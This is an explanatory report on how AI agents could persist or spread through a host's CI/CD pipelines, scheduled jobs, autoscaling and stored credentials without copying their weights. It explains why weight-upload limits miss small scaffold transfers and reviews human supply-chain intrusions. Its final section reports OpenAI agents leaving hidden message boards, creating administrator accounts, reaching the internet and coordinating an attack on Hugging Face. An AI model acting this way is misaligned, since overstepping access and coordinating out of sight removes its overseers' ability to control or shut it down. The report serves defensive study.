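# AI agents that persist or spread through a host's own automation rather than by copying their weights

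## What does it mean for an AI agent to persist or spread without copying its weights?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The software sends the model a task, carries out the action specified in the model's reply (such as running code or editing a file), and returns the result so that the model can choose the next step. Researchers who study how such agents might escape human control have paid most attention to the possibility that an agent copies its model to a computer that the model's owners do not control. A model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run it.

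An agent could also keep running, or multiply, while its weights stay where they are. Organisations already use systems that build software, launch it on a schedule, restart it after a crash and add copies when demand rises. If one of these systems relaunches an agent or launches more instances of it, the agent has persisted or spread. In this report, an agent persists when it keeps running or keeps its access after a session ends, the system restarts or someone attempts a clean-up. It spreads when more instances of it start running or it gains access to more systems. The host is the organisation or computer system where this happens.

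### The parts of a deployed agent

An AI agent usually runs on more than one computer. Redwood Research's September 2024 essay *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* separates three components. The inference server holds the weights and answers requests to the model. The scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The execution machine is where the agent's code runs and its files change. In a small setup, the scaffold and the execution machine may be on a single laptop. The inference server is nearly always somewhere else, since it needs specialised chips and many users share it.

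A Claude agent working on someone's laptop acts on the laptop, but the model runs in a data centre belonging to Anthropic, Claude's developer. The laptop gives the agent no access to that data centre. Redwood Research points out that an agent on the laptop that tried to steal its own weights would have no advantage over any other outside hacker.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has the same layout. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness runs on the user's machine and sends each request over the web to a model, at an address the user can change. The requests are "stateless", meaning the server doesn't need to remember the conversation, so the harness resends the history with every call and replaces it with a summary when it grows too long. The model provides the ability, while the text on the harness's side records what this particular agent was doing, for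 whom, and how far it had got.

Stored notes and credentials are also important for persistence. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs agents for customers. The service keeps a log of everything that happened in a session, and the model can also write files for later sessions to read. In an early design, code that the model wrote ran in the same place as the credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to another system who is asking. Anthropic's engineers saw that an attacker who obtained those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and hand work to them, so they moved the tokens out of that code's reach.

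| Part | If the agent copies its weights | If the agent goes on calling a model elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Must reach the new machine | Stay on the inference server |
| Specialised chips and serving software | Must be present at the destination | Stay with the inference server |
| Scaffold | Must move, or be installed afresh | Must run somewhere, possibly where it already runs |
| Instructions and notes | Must move if the copy is to continue the same work | Must be readable by the new instance |
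| Credentials | None needed to call its own model | Must include a key that the inference server accepts |
| Execution machine | Usually the newly acquired machine | Can be the existing one |

The middle column describes what Palisade Research, a group that tests dangerous AI capabilities, set out to demonstrate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) defines copying as transferring the prompts, weights and harness together, and counts a run as a success only when the new copy answers requests. The destination machine needed graphics processors with enough memory and, for the largest model, room for about 119 GB of weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so the experimenters had them copy the weights of Qwen, a publicly downloadable model.

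*Personality Self-Replicators*, an early 2026 essay about OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, gives the plainest example of an agent spreading without copying its weights. About 50 KB of text distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another, and everything else is a public download. In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her agent to copy itself to a rented server. Overnight, the agent rents the server on her account, installs the framework, copies its text files across and starts the second instance. Both instances have the same instructions and use a model whose weights neither of them stores. The essay's author later credited RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, with describing this case first, under the label "API only" (an API is an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

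### The automation a host already runs

In the OpenClaw example, the agent starts the second instance itself. In many organisations it would not have to, because other software regularly starts programs.

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software when its code changes. For example, when a developer corrects a misspelt word on a shop's website and saves the change to the shared code, the pipeline updates the live site a few minutes later without anyone logging in to the web server. Autoscaling automatically starts and stops machines or programs as demand changes. A ticket agency might normally run four web servers, increase to forty for the hour when tickets for a stadium concert go on sale, and then return to four.

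Infrastructure as code means declaring in files which machines, networks and permissions should exist, and having a tool create them. Suppose a university's file lists a database and two web servers for the course catalogue. If a technician deletes one of the servers by mistake, the tool recreates it the next time it runs. Scheduled jobs are simpler and much older. They are tasks that a system runs at set times without anyone starting them, such as backing up a dental practice's records at two every morning.

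Each of these follows a written instruction, and keeps following it after the person who wrote it has left or forgotten about it. Each works the same way whether the program it starts is a web server or the scaffold of an AI agent.

They also act with their own permissions. A workload identity is the set of credentials and permissions that a program, rather than a person, acts under. The backup job's workload identity lets it read the patient records. Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, so the backup job should be able to read those records but not to create new user accounts.

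In computer security, the abuse of such facilities is called "living off the land". The intruder relies on the victim's legitimate tools instead of bringing in malware. For example, an intruder might control an office's laptops through the remote-support program that its technicians already use, which leaves no foreign program for a virus scanner to find.

AI agents often work with this automation in the ordinary course of their jobs. Redwood Research observes that a model doing research inside an AI company will probably not interact directly with the code that runs its own loop. It will propose changes to that code, which the company then deploys to the scaffold servers or inference servers. Companies use agents mainly for tasks that include writing software for automated release, so an agent's contact with this automation is not a sign that anything is wrong.

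### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Reports of an agent "surviving" or "copying itself" can refer to quite different events, and a defender would have to look for different things in each case.

An agent may outlast its session, and Anthropic deliberately built this into its service. The first version kept everything in one container, a sealed-off environment for running a program. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that "when the container dies, the run dies with it." The later version keeps the session log elsewhere, so when the harness crashes, the platform can start a new one that reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event, still with only one agent. Customers want this because a hardware fault could otherwise destroy hours of work. It would count as unwanted persistence only if the people responsible had meant the agent to stop.

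Starting more instances increases the number of scaffolds calling the model, perhaps each with its own task and notes. This is also routine, and it is technically simple when the scaffolds store no state themselves. In Anthropic's design, serving more agents just means starting more harnesses. All of them may share one inference server and one copy of the weights.

In a third kind of case, no agent runs for a while. One agent finishes and leaves behind a file of notes, a working password or a permission it added to an account. A later agent, perhaps started by a different person for a different purpose, finds what was left and uses it. Information or access carries over without any process continuing, so a search of the host for running agents in the interval would find none. Memory files that pass lessons from one session to the next are a common and legitimate example.

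Of the four, only copying the model puts the weights on another server. The original inference server and the new one can then both run the model, and the new one may have no owner who would agree to switch it off.

These outcomes can combine. A scheduled job that starts a fresh agent each night and points it to the previous night's notes gives continuity of work without a long-lived process. A company might routinely use this arrangement for an agent that sorts bug reports. Whether to call it one persistent agent or a series of agents that inherit notes is partly a matter of taste. Either way, a defender who stops tonight's agent has not prevented the job from starting another tomorrow.

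### Which of them is replication?

Published work defines self-replication inconsistently. Pan, Dai, Fan and colleagues (2025) use a strict definition in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They require an agent to transfer both its essential code and the model's weights to the target device, because the replica should also be able to replicate, and neither a model nor a scaffold could do that alone. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks, uses a loose definition that counts even copying a local file as self-replication, though it grades copying to a neighbouring machine as far more serious.

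Other definitions fall in between. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) requires a second AI that has the same functionality as the first, stays alive and is separate from it. The paper also describes an AI system as scaffold code and model parameters together in one folder, which suggests that the second AI must have its own copy of both. Without that description, the wording might also cover a second scaffold that calls the same inference server.

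Sometimes a paper's experiment does not match its definition of self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as deploying weights, code and runtime environment onto other machines or clusters. Its test gives an agent tools for managing a cluster of computers and lets it trigger a replica when its own service is overloaded. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), notes that agents in the earlier experiment could keep their service available "through in-place scaling", meaning by running more of it where it already ran. "Replica" is the standard engineering word for these extra copies, but creating them is different from a model escaping to another machine.

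People disagree about whether replication requires copying weights because they have different, reasonable aims. Those who fear a model that no one can switch off require it because they care whether the copy is independent. Those measuring practical skill want tasks of increasing difficulty, and copying a file is a reasonable first task. A success rate from one kind of study is therefore weak evidence about the other.

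"Replication" fits copying the model. It also fits starting further instances if the new instance can carry on when the first stops and the writer adds a qualifier, such as "personality" in the title *Personality Self-Replicators*. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators* makes the same distinction, based on whether the agent has a model under its control, but is unsure whether the older term "rogue replication" presupposes a copy of the weights for each replicator. Leaving a password for a successor is not replication, and neither is surviving a restart, since there is still only one instance afterward.

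The term "rogue deployment" concerns permission, so it can apply whether or not an agent copies its weights. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, the 2024 essay that introduced the idea, defines it as any deployment of a model without the safety measures, inside or outside the developer's data centre. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines it as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. A rogue deployment inside the company needs no stolen weights, so Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has separate chapters on self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights out of the company) and persistent rogue internal deployment.

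### A terabyte against a few megabytes

Copying a model requires moving far more data than starting another scaffold. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. If the scaffold and its notes take up 5 MB, which is generous for an agent whose distinguishing text comes to 50 KB, the weights are 200,000 times as large. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, the 5 MB would take four seconds to upload and the terabyte more than nine days.

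One byte per parameter is a reasonable rough estimate of the size of a model's weights. Air and colleagues report 119 GB for a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, which is very close to that. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives 1.56 TB for the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. That is a little over half a byte per parameter.

Defenders have used the large size of model weights to make them harder to steal. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that a company could limit the data leaving its inference servers so tightly that stealing a model would take impractically long. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced a preliminary version of these limits, among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic's systems can block unusual increases in outgoing traffic,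 and the company expects eventually to set the limits low enough that it would be very hard to steal the weights before being detected.

A limit on outgoing data can only go so low, because it has to let customers' answers through. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell, Henniger and colleagues (2026) roughly guess that a large provider sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. Under a cap at the level of normal traffic, sending out the weights would then take one day. Compressing the text allows a tighter cap, and ordinary lossless methods raise the time to between five and ten days. Their most extreme scheme, in which a small model asks a large one a handful of yes-or-no questions, would raise it to 250 days if it worked reliably, which it does not yet.

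Under the same caps, the 5 MB of files would transfer in less than half a second at 1 TB a day, and in under two minutes at the rate that would make the weights take 250 days. Limits on outgoing data designed to stop weight theft would therefore not catch the transfer. If the new instance starts inside the host, its files don't need to cross the boundary at all.

The limits still do what they were designed to do, but some familiar reassurances cover fewer cases than they seem to. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic, and one of them contrasted a full language model with a small computer worm. Their point holds for copying weights, but an agent that spreads without copying its weights is much closer in size to the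 worm.

### Dependence on the model's provider

An agent that doesn't carry its own model is a folder of text and a program that sends requests, and it depends on a model provider to answer them. If the provider cancels the key, every instance that uses that key stops working at its next request, wherever it runs. A stolen model doesn't depend on a provider. Air and colleagues stress that each of their copies "has no external dependencies once the transfer completes", and that a spreading population of such copies would have no single off switch.

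The provider can also monitor the agent, because every step the agent takes begins with a request to the inference server. The server's owner has a record of the requests and replies unless it has agreed not to keep one. Redwood Research judges that an unauthorised scaffold that calls the AI company's own inference server is easier to prevent than one that runs the weights itself, because basic monitoring on the server should catch blatant cases. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* argues that rogue deployments inside a data centre may be much harder to prevent than weight theft, but that they are easier to shut down reliably, though doing so is expensive, because the owner knows where the data centre is.

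How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a similar case involving people rather than an agent. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work, without taking any weights. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped the company off in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the access within 90 minutes.

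An agent may also be able to switch providers. As Bolin describes, the address that Codex calls is configurable, and *Personality Self-Replicators* expects agents of the OpenClaw kind to switch models when one company blocks them. The essay suggested that only the most sophisticated models at the time could sustain a long-running agent, which kept the number of companies that mattered small. That number has since grown. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* is an openly downloadable model designed for long-running work, and Willison reports that seven providers were selling access to it through one marketplace on the day its weights were released. None of the seven can end an agent's access to the model on its own. Still, each requires an account and a means of payment, and investigators can find these accounts and companies can close them.

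Revoking a key also leaves the rest of the agent in place, because the scaffold, the notes and any scheduled job that starts the scaffold are ordinary files on the host. The job will keep launching the scaffold, which will fail without access to the model. If someone restores the key, or the scaffold holds a second one, the agent can read its notes and continue from where it stopped.

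## Which features of ordinary automation have intruders used to stay in place?

A scheduled job that keeps launching an agent after the agent's key has stopped working is doing what someone set it up to do. Most of the automation that human intruders have used was also working correctly. It ran, rebuilt, released and updated the intruders' software along with the victims' own.

Four properties of this automation matter to a defender: it runs after its author has left, it recreates what someone deletes, it acts under its own workload identity, and it reuses stored copies of software without checking them again. One system can have all four, though each is easiest to see in a particular kind of automation. Engineers built them in on purpose, so a defender can't simply turn them off.

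### Jobs that outlast their authors

A scheduler runs each job under the account named in its entry, without checking whether the person who wrote the entry still works for the organization. Suppose a clerk at a housing association schedules a list of overdue rents to go to the manager on the first of each month, then leaves for another job in March. The list still arrives in April, and perhaps for years after that, as the association would want.

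CI/CD pipelines work in much the same way, except that an event, such as a change to the code, usually starts them. Much of the public evidence about their abuse comes from GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. GitHub keeps each project's files and their full history of changes in a repository. These include the files that define the project's automated tasks, which GitHub calls workflows, so someone who can change the repository's files can often add a task that will run automatically.

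*New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used two GitHub accounts to add a malicious workflow to repositories those accounts had permission to modify. The security company Socket found the file in tens of thousands of repositories, some of which had been inactive for a decade. The workflow stole credentials, but its name and description presented it as a security check. One of the repositories belonged to Uber. The attackers could change it because one of the two accounts was that of the project's original author and still had permission to edit the code.

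The workflow was still in place a day later in the repositories that Socket examined, and it had run successfully in some of them. One day is weak evidence of how long such a workflow can last. The case is better evidence of neglect, because nobody had worked on some of these projects for ten years, and nobody had withdrawn the permission to change them.

Placing a task in a repository does not guarantee that it will run, so the number of repositories targeted can overstate an attack's reach. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* describes a campaign, reported in November 2026, in which attackers used 4,837 compromised accounts to propose changes to 61,764 repositories. According to Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, the malicious code ran in more than 1,800. That is about 3% of the repositories targeted, but still a large number for one campaign.

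### Systems that replace what someone deletes

Large websites usually run several copies of a program. An engineer specifies how many, and a control program keeps that number running.

Suppose a museum declares that three copies of its ticket-booking program should be running. If a technician deletes one by mistake, the control program finds only two and starts another, and visitors buying tickets notice nothing. If the technician deleted all three, the control program would start three more. To stop the booking program for good, the technician has to set the declared number to zero or remove the entry.

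The replacement comes from a stored template, not from the copy that disappeared. If a technician repairs a fault by hand in one running copy and that copy later crashes, the new one will have the old fault again, so the repair has to be made in the template.

The same fact can help a defender, because an unwanted change that exists only in a running copy disappears when the control program replaces that copy. Some organisations replace their machines regularly for this reason. But if an intruder has altered the declaration or the template, the host's own system will restore the foothold each time someone deletes it, and staff may wrongly think they are making progress.

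Autoscaling also replaces lost machines to match a declared number, although that number changes. Infrastructure as code recreates permissions as well as machines, which a defender might overlook. If an administrator revokes a program's access by hand but doesn't edit the files that declare it, the tool may restore that access the next time it runs.

Public evidence that intruders have relied on recreation, in which a system restarts what defenders have deleted, is weaker than the evidence for the other three properties. The two best official accounts of intruders keeping their access, one from the United States and one from the European Union, both attribute it to working credentials rather than recreation. The concern rests mainly on how these systems are known to work, which is a sound basis because Anthropic's agent service already uses recreation to recover from crashes.

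### Programs with permissions of their own

A pipeline that releases software needs credentials, such as passwords, to access other systems. At a bakery chain with an online menu, for example, the web developer can edit the menu's code but has no password for the live server. The pipeline needs that password to publish the menu, so the chain stores it, along with any others the pipeline needs, where the pipeline can fetch it during a run. GitHub calls these stored credentials "secrets".

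Giving a pipeline its own credentials for a server is usually safer than giving every developer the server's password. But the pipeline can then often do more than any of the people who edit its instructions, and the server records each change under the pipeline's name instead of a person's. The pipeline's account also stays open until someone remembers to close it, whereas a person's account is normally closed when they leave.

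GitHub described a new pattern of attacks in *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub*. Over the previous year, attackers had concentrated on stealing secrets, which they used to publish malicious software and to get into more projects. GitHub wrote that these attacks often begin with a compromised workflow.

The best-known example, from March 2025, is tj-actions' changed-files, a small add-on for GitHub workflows that lists which files a change has touched. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) that someone had compromised the add-on so that it could expose access keys, tokens and private encryption keys. The developers had by then released a corrected version.

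The official alert gives no figures for scale, so these come from less authoritative sources. The security software company ARMO says that more than 23,000 repositories used the add-on. Lil Business Blog's *The tj-actions/changed-files Supply Chain Attack* reports that 218 of them, just under 1%, demonstrably leaked secrets. It also traces the attack back through two other projects to a token stolen in late November 2024, three and a half months before the add-on was altered on 14 March. If that is right, the attackers' access passed from one project's automation to the next for months before the public heard of it.

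The add-on didn't need secrets to list changed files, but it could expose secrets because it ran in the same place as tools that did need them. So a defender who judges a program in a pipeline by its purpose will underestimate what it can reach. The same applies to an AI agent that tidies up documentation.

A campaign from autumn 2026 shows roughly how far attackers can reach with one stolen identity. In *Gheist*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), of the cloud security company Wiz, tracked attackers who tried to plant a secret-stealing workflow in every repository that each stolen GitHub token could reach. The researchers recovered more than 13,500 planted changes from more than 850 accounts, or about 16 per account. Some accounts were personal, and others gave access to the private code of large organisations.

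A recent GitHub control blocked the attack in public repositories, but it succeeded in some private ones and in some companies' own GitHub installations. By 24 October about two-thirds of the accounts were no longer available on GitHub, which McCarthy and Ramati take as a sign that someone had responded to their reports. Ose and Steindler (2026) recount in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* that GitHub had been changing its systems for some months by then. The owner of a platform can weaken the properties that help an intruder, and can do so for all of its users at once.

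### Copies that nobody checks twice

Most programs consist largely of other people's code. A developer who needs a calendar on a web page names an existing package instead of writing one, and the build system fetches the package from a registry, a public collection of packages. The best-known registry for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, is npm.

Systems keep copies of software because fetching everything again for each build would be slow. A copy may be a single package or an "image", which is a program bundled with everything it needs to run. Systems identify copies by name and version label, and use a copy if its label matches. Someone may have examined the software carefully when the organisation first adopted it, but the machines that later start new instances do not repeat the examination.

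Whoever controls a version label can also point it at different code. In the tj-actions attack, according to ARMO, the attacker pointed all of the add-on's existing version labels at altered code. A project that had requested the same version for months began to receive the altered code without having changed anything itself.

The Shai-Hulud worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next, spread in September 2025 by exploiting the trust that developers place in the npm registry. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm compromised more than 500 packages. It looked for developers' credentials, including those for GitHub and the three largest cloud providers. NCSC-NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), from New Zealand's national cybersecurity centre, adds that an automated process then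 published infected packages in the name of the developer whose credentials the worm had found.

The registry treated these as updates from a known author, so organisations that used the packages could receive the altered versions like any other update. The worm did not have to break into each organisation separately, because npm is designed to distribute packages to large numbers of strangers.

A second wave followed the removal of the infected packages. Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment, dates the first reports of it to 24 November 2025, about two months after CISA's alert. BeyondMachines, a security news site, lists packages from Postman, PostHog and Zapier among those affected. Many other developers build on these companies' tools. The second wave shows that the same route was still open after two months of publicity and official advice, but not that the worm survived in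 hiding between the waves.

### A security scanner and the European Commission

The most fully documented case of 2026 began with Aqua Security's tool Trivy, which scans software for known security weaknesses. Many organisations run it inside their pipelines.

According to Aqua Security's own timeline (2026), attackers took a privileged token from the automation that builds Trivy in late February and gained a foothold in its release process. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. The attackers kept access through the credentials that still worked, and on 19 March they published malicious versions of Trivy.

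This is the clearest public example of persistence through a release process. The developers had responded to the intrusion, and for more than two weeks they had reason to think it was over. An overlooked credential was enough to preserve the intruder's access during that time, so no malicious program had to keep running.

The altered scanner then spread through ordinary downloads. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers who downloaded certain Trivy images from Docker Hub, a public store of images, between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March. Docker and Aqua removed the images that morning. This did not delete the copies that customers had already downloaded, so Docker had to ask those customers to check their own systems.

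The European Commission was among the organisations that received the altered scanner "through normal software update channels", according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March, the day of the malicious release, the attackers obtained a key to part of the Commission's Amazon cloud account and used it to create another key under an existing user's name. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on 24 March, about possible misuse of the account and an unusual amount of network traffic. The Commission secured the account the next day and disabled both keys.

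By then the attackers had taken about 91.7 GB of compressed data, which an extortion group published on 28 March. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, 42 inside the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. It included names, email addresses and the contents of some messages. The attackers didn't alter any websites or take them offline. Their key had management rights that might have let them into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU had found no sign that they had used it that way.

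The additional key existed only briefly, but it would have kept working if the Commission had revoked only the key that the attackers first stole. It belonged to a user that the Commission itself had created.

Aqua attributes the Trivy attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026), published on 27 March, describes an operation that had already moved on from Trivy to other freely available projects. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), published in July, warns of large-scale compromises of widely used developer and security tools. WaterISAC's *FBI Warns of TeamPCP Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2026), written for water companies, says that the group used the modified tools to maintain access to victims' systems as well as to steal from them. It lists LiteLLM, which many developers use to connect their programs to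 AI models, among those tools.

ThaiCERT's *FBI Warns TeamPCP Compromised Developer Tools to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) describes what these victims had in common: a pipeline may fetch and use a malicious package automatically, without its users noticing anything abnormal. Organisations have long been advised to install updates promptly, but those that did so automatically were among the most exposed in March 2026. CERT-EU still recommends keeping software up to date, while also checking where each update comes from.

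### Five years on valid passwords

The pipeline cases went far in a short time. For an intrusion that lasted, the best evidence is older and involves much less automation.

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. In February 2024 CISA (2024) and its partners published a warning about the group, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, together with guidance on detecting intruders who live off the land. The warning confirms that the group had broken into several organisations that run essential services in the United States and its territories, including Guam, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. The group had kept its access to some of them for at least five years.

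The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis. Its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, and once inside it did very little except study its surroundings and maintain its access. In one case it had reached an industrial control system and could have moved to a second.

The group rarely used malware once it was inside. It used the administrative tools already on the victims' computers and logged in with real accounts. According to the advisory, valid credentials were the group's main means of persistence, and it returned to steal new ones. At one organisation it probably took the central database of user accounts from three different servers over four years, and at another it took the database twice in nine months. Each theft gave it current passwords, even if staff had changed them since the previous theft.

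According to the advisory on Volt Typhoon, the intruders hid among administrators' ordinary activity by using legitimate tools and valid accounts. Pipelines and scheduled jobs did not keep them in place, so the case does not prove, as is sometimes claimed, that intruders can hide in automation for years. It is relevant to automation to the extent that a program's account is also a valid account, with no regular human user to notice an unfamiliar login.

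Intruders also stayed in place largely by keeping quiet. The Commission's staff noticed an intruder within five days, partly because of an unusual volume of traffic. Volt Typhoon mostly took credentials and waited. An AI agent that had to keep calling a model would find it hard to be as quiet while working, though a password it left behind would generate no traffic.

### The part that AI played

People planned these campaigns and chose their aims, which were theft, extortion or preparation for sabotage. None of them involved an AI agent trying to keep itself running. The campaigns are evidence about the routes and how well defenders watch them, but not about whether an agent would try to use those routes or how well it would do.

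AI may have had a role in one of these cases. ARMO says that an autonomous AI agent calling itself hackerbot-claw carried out the first theft from Trivy, on 27 and 28 February 2026. Aqua, in its timeline, says only that "attackers" took the token. If ARMO is right, the agent's break-in opened the way for the malicious releases three weeks later. But according to Aqua, what persisted in between was a set of working credentials, so the case is no evidence that the agent itself stayed in place.

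Shai-Hulud comes closest to an intrusion that sustained itself, since no person had to select each new victim. Its behaviour was fixed when it was written, whereas an AI agent chooses its next step as it goes and could in principle respond to a defence that its makers had not foreseen. Even without any judgement, the worm got into more than 500 packages, which suggests that spreading through trusted automation takes less skill than one might expect. The hard part for an attacker was obtaining the first credentials. After that, npm and its users' own systems did most of the distribution.

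### Agents as ordinary pipeline workers

Companies now put AI agents in their build pipelines on purpose, so finding one there no longer makes a defender suspicious the way finding a web browser might.

GitHub's *Continuous AI in practice* proposes "background agents that operate in your repository the way CI jobs do" for tasks that traditional pipelines can't handle. Those pipelines run checks with a definite answer, such as whether a program still passes its tests, but they can't judge whether the program's instructions still match what it does. To set up an agent, a developer describes the task in plain English, and a tool turns the description into a normal GitHub workflow, which runs the agent on a schedule or when a specified event occurs. These workflows use the same machines and come under the same policies as a company's other automated tasks. GitHub opened the system to the public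 as a preview in June (GitHub, 2026), and Carvana, an American used-car retailer, is among the early users.

GitHub's examples are mundane. One agent writes a daily report on a project's activity, another updates translations when the English text changes, and a third looks for documentation that has become wrong. In one experiment, an agent worked on a project for 45 days and wrote more than 1,400 tests for about $80 in model fees, or less than $2 a day. In this setting, an agent that starts itself every morning for six weeks, reads the code and adds to it for almost no money is a success.

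GitHub also expects the number to grow, with repositories running many small agents that each handle a single chore. Idan Gazit, the head of its research group, looks forward to developers easily defining agents "for anything you want off your plate permanently". Customers want that permanence, as the housing association did for its monthly list of rents.

None of this makes the legitimate agents dangerous, and GitHub limits what they can do. By default, they can read a repository but not change it. A developer has to specify what each agent may produce, such as a report or a proposed change, and the system blocks anything else. The agents don't merge their own changes into the code, and the system logs what they do. These limits are stricter than those many companies used when they first put agents in pipelines. GitHub notes in *Automate repository tasks with GitHub Agentic Workflows* that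 developers can also run a coding agent directly inside a standard workflow, which often gives the agent more permission than its task requires.

An unauthorised agent in a pipeline would therefore be one among many legitimate ones. An agent that updates translations normally has a schedule, a key for a model provider, a file of instructions and permission to propose changes. A defender can tell from these that an agent is running, but not whether anyone approved it. A reassuring name does not show approval either. In the October 2026 campaign, repository owners found that a new "security audit" was stealing their credentials.

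## Have AI agents already used a host's infrastructure this way?

AI agents have partly done this. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left notes, accounts and stolen keys in the company's own systems, and later agents found and used them. Agents also once got another company's build pipeline to run their code. But the published reports describe no agent that copied its own weights or set up a job or service to keep itself running.

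Most of the evidence comes from one incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August 2026: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both mainly describe how the break-in happened, but the evidence relevant to persistence is what remained after each agent's run had ended.

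A run is one agent's attempt at one task. OpenAI starts the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer in the cloud, and gives it a budget of computation. The run normally ends when the agent submits an answer or uses up the budget. OpenAI intended most of these agents to work in isolation, so it did not intend them to leave anything for one another.

### A message board in the package store

Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents sometimes needed to install software. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a service that fetches and stores software packages. The agents reached it with a shared login. Agents that had no direct contact could use the service to leave each other messages.

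On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the package service asking any other agent to upload the file. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. The shared login already allowed them to write files, so at this stage they weren't breaking into anything. OpenAI later called the collection of notes a "message board".

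By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the package service, partly with information from the board. On 26 June agents in a cybersecurity evaluation obtained administrator access to the service and created two administrator accounts. Such an account remains after its creator's sandbox shuts down. Over the following week agents also installed add-ons that gave them lasting control of the service.

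The volume of agent activity eventually caused the service to fail late on 4 July. Staff investigated and found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, then took the service offline and replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect, because the people leading the response did not yet understand its significance. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

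### The board's return

The rebuilt service had none of the old notes or accounts, and OpenAI no longer gave new tasks the shared login. But agents had a new message board on it by the afternoon of 8 July, and a second, much busier one by that night.

METR traced the busier board to a single agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent noticed signs of other agents using the same service and left a request for help where they might see it. It did not know about the board that other agents had started about five hours earlier. Within three hours, more than 50 agents were posting.

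OpenAI points to training to explain why the board came back so quickly. Nothing left on the server explains it. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which had trained during the weeks when the first board was available. Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a high score. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during the run.

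The rebuild therefore removed the notes but probably not the tendency to write them, which by then was part of the model. Such a tendency is easy to overlook because it involves no file, password or process on the host. A defender could wipe every machine and still see the same behaviour from the next agent running on the same model.

Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so most never joined. The board grew because agents that OpenAI had started kept finding it, not because agents created new ones.

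Work could continue beyond a single agent's budget if the agent handed it over to another. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder posted its notes for the new agent, which then referred to the founder in its reasoning as its predecessor. The new agent then coordinated hundreds of others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. The founder kept running for some hours after the hand-over, but the larger projects no longer depended on it.

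At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the Hugging Face attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. Activity on the board fell, but the board remained. After 13 July, a later group of agents found it and adopted a method the first group had invented for proving who had written a message.

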